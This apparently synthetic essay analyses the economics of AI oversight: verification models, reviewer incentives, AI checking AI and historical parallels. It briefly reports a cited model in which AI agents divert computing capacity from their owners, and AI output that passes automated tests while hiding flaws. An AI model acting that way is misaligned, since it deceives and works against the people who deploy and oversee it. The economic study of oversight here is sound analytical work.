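# Whether the capacity to oversee AI raises and concentrates the gains from it

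## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft documents, write software and sort records far more cheaply than people can, but somebody has to find their mistakes or bear the losses. Some economists and management researchers argue that once production is cheap, the scarce input is the capacity to monitor, test and correct AI systems, and that whoever has that capacity will take most of the gains.

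*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, that verification is becoming a company's "most defensible" production technology. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong of the University of Hong Kong predict that firms which move their best people from producing work to verifying it will gain the most. Such claims combine two predictions, that oversight raises the return on AI and that the extra return goes to a few firms. The two need separate evidence, because an input can be useful to every firm in a market without giving any of them an advantage over the others.

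Other researchers see oversight mainly as a burden that slows adoption. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that police forces can have the promised automation only as far as they relax oversight, because real oversight uses up the time and expertise they hoped to free. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) similarly argues that in software engineering, AI speeds up the writing of code but people review it no faster, so the net gain shrinks as review grows and can turn negative. That argument rests on a synthesis of earlier work and a hypothetical curve, and the paper does not measure the net gain.

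The kind of work matters a good deal. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four families of AI model on six document tasks of the sort that regulated financial firms do every day, and estimated how much of the output a person would still have to read. Ahuja concludes that AI is worth using even under full review when checking takes much less work than producing, as when the task is to copy fixed fields out of a fund document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the judgement oneself. This conclusion is an inference, because Ahuja measured the share of output that needs review and did not time any reviewers.

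Oversight capacity means the people, tools, data and routines that let an organisation monitor, test and correct its AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies' own research, distinguishes the ability to oversee from the oversight that takes place, and notes that cost or negligence can lead an organisation to skip checks it could have made.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) takes this definition from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and includes steam power, electricity and the internet as examples. In 2018 Teece still placed AI one step lower, among "enabling technologies" that might eventually qualify. Such technologies usually need complements, which are inputs that raise the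 return on another input when a firm uses the two together, as the electric motor did for electricity. A complementary asset is something a firm needs besides a technology to profit from it.

### Who profits from an innovation

The economist David Teece published the standard account of complementary assets in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, begins with the British company EMI. An EMI engineer, Godfrey Hounsfield, invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the year the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

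Teece's explanation has two parts. Rivals could take the scanner apart and copy its main features, since patents gave only limited protection. The machine was also far more sophisticated than the usual hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing, which EMI could not supply and was slow to see as important. General Electric and Technicare already had service staff, experienced salespeople and a reputation with hospitals. The profit went to the firms with these assets because the assets, unlike the scanner, were not open to imitation.

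The kind of complementary asset therefore matters. Generic assets serve many purposes and need no tailoring to the innovation. A maker of running shoes, for example, can use ordinary factory equipment for nearly everything except the moulds for the soles. With specialised assets, the dependence between asset and innovation runs one way. With cospecialised assets, each depends on the other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the dedicated repair facilities it needed. Any firm can obtain generic assets, so they bring no lasting profit. Specialised assets are hard to obtain by contract because the supplier has to invest in something that loses its value if the deal breaks down. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* applies the distinction to whole industries. The hypothesis is that when a new technology makes old skills obsolete, established firms do better if newcomers need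 specialised assets to reach the market than if they need only generic ones.

A specialised asset in fixed supply can become a bottleneck that limits the output of the whole process. Its owner can then extract profit from both inventors and imitators. Teece thought that established firms could take all of the profit in the rare case where they have an airtight monopoly over such assets and the invention is easy to copy. His 2018 paper adds that the bottleneck can shift from one asset to another over time.

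AI fits the pattern in one respect. The company that supplies an AI model (the provider) usually sells access to many companies that use it in their own products or work (the deployers), so a deployer gets no lasting lead from a model that its rivals can rent too. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, conclude that the lasting profit will depend on what they call accountability assets: the evidence, review and sign-off that let a responsible party defend an AI output afterwards. They expect firms to keep these assets in-house when verification is costly and responsibility is hard to transfer. When verification is cheap and responsibility is easy to transfer, they expect the work to become a component that anyone can call up. Their paper offers a theory with illustrations but no data, so data are still needed to tell whether oversight capacity behaves more like Mazda's repair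 shops or a shoe factory.

### When checking pays

Teece's argument concerns the division of a gain. Whether oversight produces a gain at all is a question about complementarity, for which economists have an exact condition. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. Take two yes-or-no choices, using AI and having oversight, and write V(AI, oversight) for the firm's result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two are complements if

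V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

The left side is the gain from AI with oversight in place, and the right side is the gain from AI without it. (Milgrom and Roberts also admit the borderline case in which the two sides are equal.)

Suppose a firm uses AI to produce 1,000 outputs, and 5% are wrong. Each correct output is worth $20 after the cost of running the AI. Each wrong output that nobody catches costs $600 in refunds, repairs and lost business. If the firm checks nothing, the 950 correct outputs bring in $19,000 and the 50 errors cost $30,000, so the firm loses $11,000.

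Now suppose the firm checks every output. Its verification cost, the cost of establishing that work is correct and does what the firm wanted, is $5 an output, or $5,000 in all. The check catches 80% of the errors, and the firm throws those 40 outputs away. The ten errors it misses cost $6,000. Subtracting both costs from the $19,000 leaves a gain of $8,000.

Without AI there are no outputs to sell or check, so V is zero with or without oversight. The gain from AI is $8,000 with oversight and −$11,000 without, so the condition holds. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the condition is symmetric, so if oversight raises the value of AI, AI raises the value of oversight by the same amount. They used the idea to explain why foreign firms that copied single pieces of Japanese management often failed. Adopting half of a system can leave a firm worse off than adopting none of it, as unchecked AI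 does in this example.

The result depends on the numbers. Checking is profitable when the average damage per output (the error rate times the cost of an error) exceeds $6.25, which is the $5 cost of a check divided by the 80% of errors it catches. At a 5% error rate, the average damage is $30. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the damage falls to $3, and the firm earns $16,900 without checking and $14,300 with it. The AI and the reviewers are then no longer complements, and the firm does better to leave the reviewers idle. Checking stops being profitable when the error rate falls below about 1%.

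The cost of an error affects the answer in the same way. With 5% of outputs wrong, checking costs more than it saves if an error costs less than $125. Unchecked use makes a loss once an error costs more than $380, while checked use stays profitable up to $1,400. The view that oversight holds back adoption is therefore right for work where errors are cheap, but wrong where they cost between $380 and $1,400, because a firm that cannot check outputs in that range has no reason to adopt AI.

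Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold from a model in which the worker chooses how long to check. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. As long as the AI errs more often than that, a worker who knows the true error rate lets through the same number of errors, between eight and nine per 1,000 outputs, so a better AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work.

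A firm has to know its error rate to use any such threshold, and it can learn the rate only by checking. Under the standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, the firm in the example would need to audit roughly 290 outputs without finding an error before it could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass such an audit only about one time in four. So the firm needs a fair amount of oversight capacity to establish that it can safely skip oversight. A firm that mistakes a 5% error rate for 0.5% skips the check, expecting to make $16,900, and loses $11,000 instead. Lijo tested a mistake of this size on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when told the true rate. The experiment covered one AI model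 and no human reviewers.

Cheaper checking also raises the gain from AI. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers using a plain AI tool would have had to read everything, because nothing in its output showed them where to look. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share they would have had to read fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. If the firm in the example could skip half of its checks and still catch as many errors, its gain would rise from $8,000 to $10,500.

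The example so far assumes that the firm pays for all of its errors, but firms often do not. External harm is damage that a firm causes to others and does not pay for. If outsiders bear $550 of each $600 loss, the firm's own average loss is only $2.50 per output. That is below the $6.25 at which checking is worthwhile, so the firm prefers not to check even though 5% of its outputs are wrong.

| Case | Result without checks | Result with checks |
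|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, firm pays all $600 per error | −$11,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.5% wrong, firm pays all $600 | $16,900 | $14,300 |
| 5% wrong, firm pays $50, outsiders $550 | $16,500 | $13,500 |
| The same case, counting outsiders' losses | −$11,000 | $8,000 |

### Four tests

The example yields four questions to put to any case in which oversight is supposed to bring large and concentrated gains.

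1. Return: does oversight raise the return on AI?
2. Copying: is the oversight hard for rivals to buy or copy?
3. Capture: does the owner of the oversight keep the gain?
4. Harm: does the firm bear the harm of doing without oversight?

The return test is the inequality above, and it is harder to apply to real firms than to invented ones. Nobody can observe the same firm with and without oversight at the same time, so researchers compare different firms. But a well-managed firm may be good at both AI and oversight without either helping the other. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* shows that several common statistical procedures can go wrong in similar ways here, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Its proposed remedy requires a factor that pushes firms towards one practice but is unrelated to how well that practice would suit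 them, and evidence of this kind is rare.

A firm can pass the return test and still gain no advantage over its rivals. If a contractor sells the $5 check to anyone who asks, every firm in the market can earn $8,000 per 1,000 outputs. The firms then compete for customers until the price of a correct output falls from $20 to about $11.58, which leaves them no profit. Oversight has delivered the gains its advocates promise from using AI, but those gains have gone to customers. A firm stays ahead only if its rivals cannot buy the same capacity from a contractor. That capacity might be intangible capital, meaning productive assets without physical form, such as trained staff, redesigned processes or years of data on how a system fails. Size can also protect a firm's advantage if checking has a fixed cost, which does not grow with output and is therefore lower per unit for a large organisation.

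Even when oversight is hard to copy, the gain from it may go to someone other than the firm that uses it. If the firm depends on a single AI provider, the provider can raise its fee by up to $8 an output before the firm gives up on AI. Reviewers with rare skills can ask for the same money as wages, and an outside checking company without competitors could charge $13 for the $5 check. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, profit and fewer jobs as possible results of higher output per worker. Which of these occur depends on competition, ownership, taxation and bargaining. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market's sales, profits or productivity gains, so firms can keep the gains from oversight without those gains being concentrated. For example, a thousand firms could each keep the gain from their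 own hard-to-copy oversight.

The harm test is relevant to whether a firm will pay for oversight. In the example, checking is worthwhile for the firm only if it bears at least $125 of each $600 loss. Liability law, insurance and the loss of customers can all raise its share. More checking may still not benefit society. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work, and every diversion adds to the risk of a loss that all firms share. Each owner takes that risk as given. Pinter found that if all firms spend more on verification and keep the same AI capacity, welfare may not rise, because wages go up, useful AI work becomes less profitable and the agents' incentive to divert partly returns. However, a small coordinated shift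 of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare.

The four tests also require different measurements. Studies of AI in firms report adoption (whether a firm uses AI), output (how much it produces) or profit, and people often confuse them. In the example, the firm delivers 950 correct outputs whether or not it checks, so neither a survey of adoption nor a count of correct work would show a difference between the two policies, even though they differ by $19,000. When the contractor's check is open to everyone, adoption and output rise across the market but profit does not. When outsiders bear most of the harm, profit is also a poor guide, because the firm that skips its checks reports $3,000 more than the firm that makes them.

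## A model in which checking is the scarce input

In the last section's worked example, a check always cost $5 and the firm could buy as many as it wanted. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues instead assume that computing makes AI work steadily cheaper, while the cost of a check depends on how long a mistake stays hidden and how much experience people have. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They conclude that the supply of reliable checking will replace the supply of intelligence as the limit on what an economy gains from AI.

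### Two costs and four kinds of task

The model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and i is a task's place in the line. The cost of having AI do task i is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C is the scale of automation: computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. If K_C doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. Firms hand a task to AI when this cost is below the wage, w.

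The cost of verifying task i is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here t_fb(i) is the feedback time, or how long it takes to find out whether a result is right. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait ten years to learn whether the choice was right. S_nm is the stock of human experience, which lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out. Firms check a task only if that cost is below the verification budget B, the most they will pay to check it.

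Catalini and colleagues count the wait for a result as a cost of checking, even if reading the proposal takes an hour and the result takes years. They reason that whoever signs off on the work stays responsible for it until the result is known. But their formula counts the whole wait whether the possible loss is ten dollars or ten million. The size and frequency of errors, which determined whether checking was worthwhile in the earlier example, can enter the formula only through B.

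The two costs sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: AI works and people check | Runaway risk zone: AI works and nobody checks |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: people work and others can judge the result | Pure tacit zone: people work and others can hardly judge the result |

The runaway risk zone matters most to the argument. Firms have an incentive to use AI there because it is cheaper than a person, but no incentive to check it because checking costs more than they will pay.

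Three more quantities measure the damage. The verifiable share, s_v, is the part of AI work that people can afford to check. (Catalini and colleagues first define it as a share of all tasks, but for measuring damage they take it as a share of the tasks that firms have given to AI.) Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems do what people intended. L_a is the amount of AI labour that firms use. The damage is then

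X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

or, in words, the amount of AI labour, times the share that nobody can afford to check, times the degree to which AI departs from what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call X_A the "Trojan Horse" externality, because such work passes automated tests and looks like good output until it fails. It is a form of external harm, and "the leak" is a simpler name for it. Their examples include a program with a hidden security flaw and an investment fund whose steady returns conceal the risk of a collapse.

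### More AI without more checking

In a numerical example, the wage and the stock of experience are 1, the verification budget is 0.3, and alignment is 0.9. Feedback time equals i, so the tasks that are hardest to automate also take longest to judge.

With K_C at 0.4, AI is cheaper than people for tasks from 0 to 0.4, but firms can afford to check only those from 0 to 0.3. The unverified zone is the remaining 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.4. If firms spread 100 units of AI labour evenly over the automated tasks, they can check 75 units, which leaves 25 unchecked. The leak is 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5.

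Now let K_C double to 0.8 and AI labour double to 200 units. Firms automate tasks up to 0.8 but can still check only those up to 0.3.

| | Before | More AI | More AI and a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of automation, K_C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI labour, L_a | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Verification budget, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unverified zone, as a share of all tasks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Verifiable share of AI work, s_v | 75% | 37.5% | 75% |
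| Verified AI labour | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Leak, X_A | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

The amount of AI labour has doubled, but people can still verify only 75 units, so the leak has grown fivefold. Raising the budget to 0.6 doubles the verified labour and cuts the leak to 5. Halving the feedback time would do the same, which is why Catalini and colleagues want firms to invest in observability tools, which show people what AI systems are doing.

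AI and oversight are complements in this example. With a budget of 0.6, the growth in AI raises verified labour from 100 units to 150. With a budget of 0.3, it adds nothing. The model therefore passes the return test, but largely because Catalini and colleagues count only verified AI labour as production. In the middle column, 125 units go unchecked. Of these, 12.5 are the leak, and the other 112.5 do what people wanted but still add nothing to output.

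The importance of oversight in the model depends heavily on what unchecked work is worth. The firm in the earlier example earned $20 on every correct output, checked or not. If all correct AI labour counts as equally useful, the growth in AI raises useful labour from 97.5 units to 187.5 without any extra checking. On that assumption, the larger checking budget adds only 7.5 units, or 15 if each leaked unit also destroys a unit of good work, compared with the 75 it adds to verified labour.

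Catalini and colleagues value unchecked AI work at so little because they argue that buyers who cannot tell careful work from careless work will pay only the price of the careless kind, and careful suppliers will leave the market. This is plausible for an engineering calculation, where one hidden error can ruin the whole job, but less so for a draft email, whose reader can see most of the faults.

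The model also does not determine whether checking will keep up with AI. Catalini and colleagues prove that the automated share of tasks approaches 100% as K_C grows, while experience, budgets and feedback times limit the share that people can check. In the model, the gap between the two shares widens only if budgets, experience and tools improve too slowly, although the paper describes it as bound to widen. The model has no equation for how fast tools improve.

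The core model also takes firms' budgets as given. Catalini and colleagues sketch an extension in which each firm sets its budget by weighing the cost of checking against the part of the leak it must pay for. As in the earlier example, a firm that pays for little of the harm has little reason to check. If firms pay for none of it, Catalini and colleagues expect spending on checking to fall to the minimum.

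Pinter's result about the minimum level of verification is less bleak. In Pinter's model, owners choose their AI capacity and their verification spending together. The first small amount of verification costs almost nothing and brings a positive return, so an owner whose AI agents divert some capacity always buys some verification. The results differ because the owner in Pinter's model loses the diverted capacity, whereas the leak in the other model can fall entirely on other people.

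### Where future checkers come from

So far the stock of experience has stayed at 1. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the tasks on which beginners learn. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the model, experience changes according to

change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d · S_nm

where T_m is the time people spend on work that AI could take over, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. The stock settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d.

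Catalini and colleagues assume for one of their diagrams that T_m shrinks in proportion to the share of tasks left to people. In the example, that share falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Without simulated practice, experience therefore falls from 1 to one third in the long run, and every check costs three times as much. A budget of 0.3 now covers only tasks up to 0.1. Firms can verify 25 of the 200 units of AI labour, down from 75 before AI improved, and the leak reaches 17.5.

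Experts face a related problem, the "codifier's curse", in which checking AI output makes their own work cheaper to automate later. Every time a lawyer corrects an AI draft or an engineer rejects a change, the correction becomes training data for the next system. An expert who refuses to supply corrections gains little, because a competitor will accept the fee.

There is some evidence that junior work is being lost. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. But the study measured employment, and nobody can yet know how well the people who missed those jobs will check AI work in ten years.

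It is also uncertain whether reviewing teaches people to review. Verification time does not appear in the equation for experience, so the people in the model learn nothing from checking. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives some support for that assumption. It argues that people acquire lasting expertise by explaining, correcting errors and reasoning under uncertainty, and that AI can spare beginners that effort. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a missing clause. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they had the information they needed to notice. Those errors are evidence that people trust automated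 systems too much, which can happen without any loss of skill.

Catalini and colleagues advise companies to train juniors by rotating them through supervised verification work. Under their equation, this work would add to experience only if it counted as practice. If it does, the shortage of checkers depends partly on how companies organise training.

Their main remedy is simulated practice, which they compare to a pilot's flight simulator. In the model, each hour of it replaces an hour of lost working time. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, a 2026 interview, Catalini also advises juniors to build things with AI, find out what is wrong with them and try again, because the tools offer a faster path to experience than older colleagues had. One limit of simulation, according to the paper, is that AI can also learn to do any task that people can simulate perfectly. Simulated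 practice can bring people up to the limit of existing knowledge but not beyond it.

### From scarce checking to a few winners

Catalini and colleagues' argument for concentration depends mainly on records of past failures. A payments company with years of fraud cases and disputed charges can recognise an odd transaction that would puzzle a newcomer. Each settled case becomes a precedent that makes later cases quicker to judge. They write the cost of a check as

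c_H(i) = (w · t_fb(i) / S_nm) · (1/χ)

where χ grows with the firm's records. If χ is 2 for an established firm and 1 for a newcomer, the established firm's checks cost half as much. At a budget of 0.3, it can check tasks up to 0.6 while the newcomer stops at 0.3. The established firm can then offer reliable work on more tasks, win more customers and collect more records. In other words, trust has economies of scale.

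Not all data have this effect. Catalini and colleagues expect general AI models to learn in time most of what finished programs and signed contracts can teach them about what to produce. Records of what went wrong are harder to find in public: a lawyer's changes to a draft, an engineer's reason for blocking a release, a near-accident. They therefore expect old firms in regulated industries to have an advantage. The records also have to be authentic. If fake accounts and AI-generated reviews fill a platform, having more records may make new cases harder to judge.

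Catalini and colleagues describe two further routes to concentration. Firms with plenty of capital can guarantee AI work and pay when it fails. The best human checkers may also gather in a few such firms, creating what the paper calls a "specialized oligopoly" in high-assurance verification. Catalini says in an MIT Sloan School of Management article (Murray, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*) that the profits will go to the companies that understand the risks and can underwrite them.

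Catalini and colleagues do not derive this part of the argument from their model. The core model has no competing firms or new entrants, and it takes wages and budgets as given. In the formula with χ, they assume that records make checks cheaper, but the formula does not specify how quickly the benefit tails off. If the benefit stopped after 10,000 settled cases, a market that produces a million cases a year would have room for many firms with equally cheap checks. If each new case still helped after a billion, one firm might take the whole market. The paper has no data on which is closer to the truth.

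| Claim | Basis in the paper |
|---|---|
| If AI spreads and checking capacity does not grow, more AI work goes unverified | Derived from the two cost formulas |
| Less hands-on work makes checks more expensive | Derived, if wages stay fixed and reviewing teaches nothing |
| Firms spend less on checks when others bear the harm | Derived in a brief extension |
| Past cases make later checks cheaper | Assumed |
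| A few firms will dominate high-assurance verification | Asserted, without a model of competition |

Other parts of the paper point towards less concentration. Catalini and colleagues say that firms check too little because one firm's checks produce precedents, tools and safety knowledge that help every other firm, while the firm that pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. But knowledge that spreads so easily cannot also be a strong barrier to rivals, so the two arguments are compatible only if some of the knowledge, such as methods and tools, spreads while the detailed records stay private. Catalini and colleagues think that such private records have "strong natural monopoly characteristics", and they want governments to fund public registries of failures and require common audit formats. These measures would help newcomers and make the predicted oligopoly less likely.

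They also recommend blockchains for keeping and sharing such records. Catalini has a professional background in this technology. Murray notes that he founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab and co-founded Lightspark, a payments company. Finally, they expect AI to reduce the size a firm needs to be, perhaps to one person directing many AI agents. That would let more small firms compete, at least in work that customers can judge for themselves.

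The capture test raises a further difficulty because the scarce input in the model is human experience, which belongs to people. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where experts' pay rises faster than their skill. If pay grows with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, a checker with twice the experience finishes in half the time but costs 2.8 times as much per hour, so the check costs 41% more. Much of the gain from scarce verification would then go to the experts as wages. It could later pass to their employers through the codifier's curse, as the employers record what the experts know. The core model cannot show how the gain would be divided, because it does not determine wages.

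### Keeping a checker attentive

In the model, a firm that can afford a check gets a real one. But a person paid to review AI work can approve it without looking, and the temptation to do so grows as the AI improves. The more reliable the AI, the more a firm must therefore pay to keep its human checker attentive, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human–AI contracting paradox.

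Suppose careful review of one output costs the reviewer effort worth $5. The firm cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a lazy reviewer earns the bonus on 90% of outputs, while a careful reviewer who finds every error earns it on all of them. Careful work therefore raises the chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be about $50 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, it must be about $500. Because almost every output is correct, the firm pays this bonus almost every time.

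The paradox has a large effect on when firms will check. At the same assumed cost of $600 per error, a firm that could observe effort and pay $5 for it would find checking worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.8%. If the firm has to rely on bonuses for correct output, checking stops being worthwhile below about 9%. Between those rates, the check is worth more than the effort it takes, but a firm that relies on bonuses does better without it.

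This complicates Catalini and colleagues' prediction, because a need for checkers may not create demand for them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three responses that can be rational for a company. It can delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. None of these brings a premium to the firm with the best checkers. The paradox does support Catalini and colleagues' warning that firms will use a lot of AI without checking it.

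How far the paradox extends depends on how a firm can pay. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises linearly with correct answers, the cost grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate, which is the rule behind the $50 and $500. They also prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, payments grow without limit as errors vanish, even if the scheme uses spot checks or compares several reviewers. But the minimum they establish for such schemes in general rises much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, this minimum doubles for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, while the linear bonus rises tenfold. Their proofs assume that pay cannot go below zero, so the firm cannot fine a careless reviewer.

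As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant a wrong AI answer in a small share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting each one. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each correction earns $100, a careful reviewer earns an average of $5 a case and a careless one earns nothing. The bonus is the same whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.01% of the time. In this example, planting errors reduces the cost of attention at a 1% error rate from $500 a case to $5, plus the cost of preparing the tests.

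The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. Firms can easily produce many planted errors by altering correct AI answers, but these may not look like natural mistakes. Old AI errors that somebody has already corrected look more realistic, but a firm needs a stock of them. Records of past failures could therefore lower an established firm's cost of keeping reviewers attentive, as well as its cost of judging answers. But the method is public, and a newcomer can begin with altered answers, so planted errors probably do more to raise the return on AI than to protect any one firm's lead.

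Even attentive reviewers can misuse an AI's advice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of professional radiologists. Those with an AI diagnostic tool performed about as well as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists. They used the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight, and did not allow for how often the AI was looking at the same information they were. Their employers could have paid for every review and still gained nothing from combining the two. Cachon suggests that people should learn which tasks AI does reliably and save their attention for the rest, and that tools that speed up inspection would help. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, such tools lower the cost of verification without requiring more experts.

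### When a machine does the checking

If people are too expensive or too inattentive, firms can use another AI system to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues let a firm choose the cheaper of a human check and a machine check. The machine check costs ξ/K_C, where ξ is the amount of computing a check requires. With ξ at 0.2 and K_C at 0.4, it costs 0.5, which is above the budget of 0.3. Doubling K_C to 0.8 lowers the cost to 0.25, so firms can afford to check every task. In the model, the unverified zone then disappears and the leak falls to zero.

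Catalini and colleagues reply that this result is an illusion, because AI systems share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and a second system checks its work. If the second system misses 20% of the errors, ten remain. But if it learned from much the same data as the first, it may accept the same wrong answers. If it misses 90% of the errors, 45 remain, while the firm believes it has checked everything. The firm can easily overestimate the second system, because it may have an excellent record on other material.

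In the model, this appears as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which AI drifts away from what people want. Catalini and colleagues say the penalty is much greater than one but do not estimate it. If it were 10, alignment that had settled at 0.9 would fall in the long run to about 0.47. In the example with 200 units of AI labour and a budget of 0.3, the 125 units that people cannot check within that budget would produce a leak of about 66 instead of 12.5, and none of it would appear in the firm's own figures.

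In the model, drift depends on the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do and the share that firms can verify, and the penalty multiplies that gap. If machine checks count as verification, the gap is zero and the penalty has no effect, however large it is. The reply therefore works only if verification means what people can check without the machine. It also assumes that shared blind spots are severe, which depends on the systems involved. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend using models of different origins to check one another, which makes sense only if AI checkers can be independent enough to help.

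Computer-checked proofs in mathematics are a clearer counterexample. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The program does not learn from examples, so it does not share the blind spots of an AI that wrote the proof. It may take minutes to check a proof that took an AI system days to find. The check needs very little human experience, the input that Catalini and colleagues expect to remain scarce.

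Catalini and colleagues accept this case, which they call "easy verification", and say that people can safely use AI to find new proofs without understanding how it found them. But their definitions limit how much the example can weaken their conclusion. Once a form of checking becomes measurable, such as a software test that a program either passes or fails, they count it as execution, not verification. Human checking remains the scarce input partly because their definition of verification excludes whatever a machine can check. The useful question is how much valuable work will still need human checking.

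Catalini tells Farsight that AI will make legal review, financial modelling and medical triage measurable, as it is already doing with software, which comes first because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. He makes exceptions for frontier research, politics and other fields that depend on agreement between people. If he is right about legal and financial work, checking in those fields could become cheaper along with production. That would ease the shortage of human checkers in fields where the paper expects the shortage to produce large profits.

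Proof checking is also too easy to copy to be a source of lasting profit. The proof checker Lean is free, so a university, a start-up and a large AI company can all use it. Lean raises the return on AI in mathematics without giving its owner control over who benefits. An AI company can still lead by finding better proofs, but that lead comes from producing proofs rather than checking them.

Few business tasks can be checked the way a proof can. A program can check a proof because mathematicians have stated exactly what counts as correct. Nobody has an equally exact standard for a good merger, a fair dismissal or a contract that omits nothing important. Even in mathematics, a person has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended question, because the program will accept any valid proof, even if it proves the wrong theorem.

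## Electric motors and computers: earlier gains that waited for complements

Catalini and colleagues have no data on how the gains from better checking would spread between firms, but there is some from two earlier general-purpose technologies. Factories installed electric motors, and offices installed computers, for many years before productivity rose much, because both needed complements that took a long time to build.

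The economic historian Paul David compared the two cases in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). American firms had by then been buying computers for years, but productivity was growing unusually slowly. David argued that an observer in 1900 could likewise have complained that productivity was growing slowly despite electricity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) extended the account to Britain and Japan.

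### One motor for the factory, then one for each machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. If a main shaft broke, a room or even the whole factory stopped.

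American factories probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first the motor simply replaced the steam engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could then switch off the machines it was not using, and it typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

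"Unit drive" put a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, and it usually cost more to install. Manufacturers chose it anyway because they could place machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Removing the shafts also let overhead cranes carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building and made room for better lighting. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a factory could expand without rehanging its shafts.

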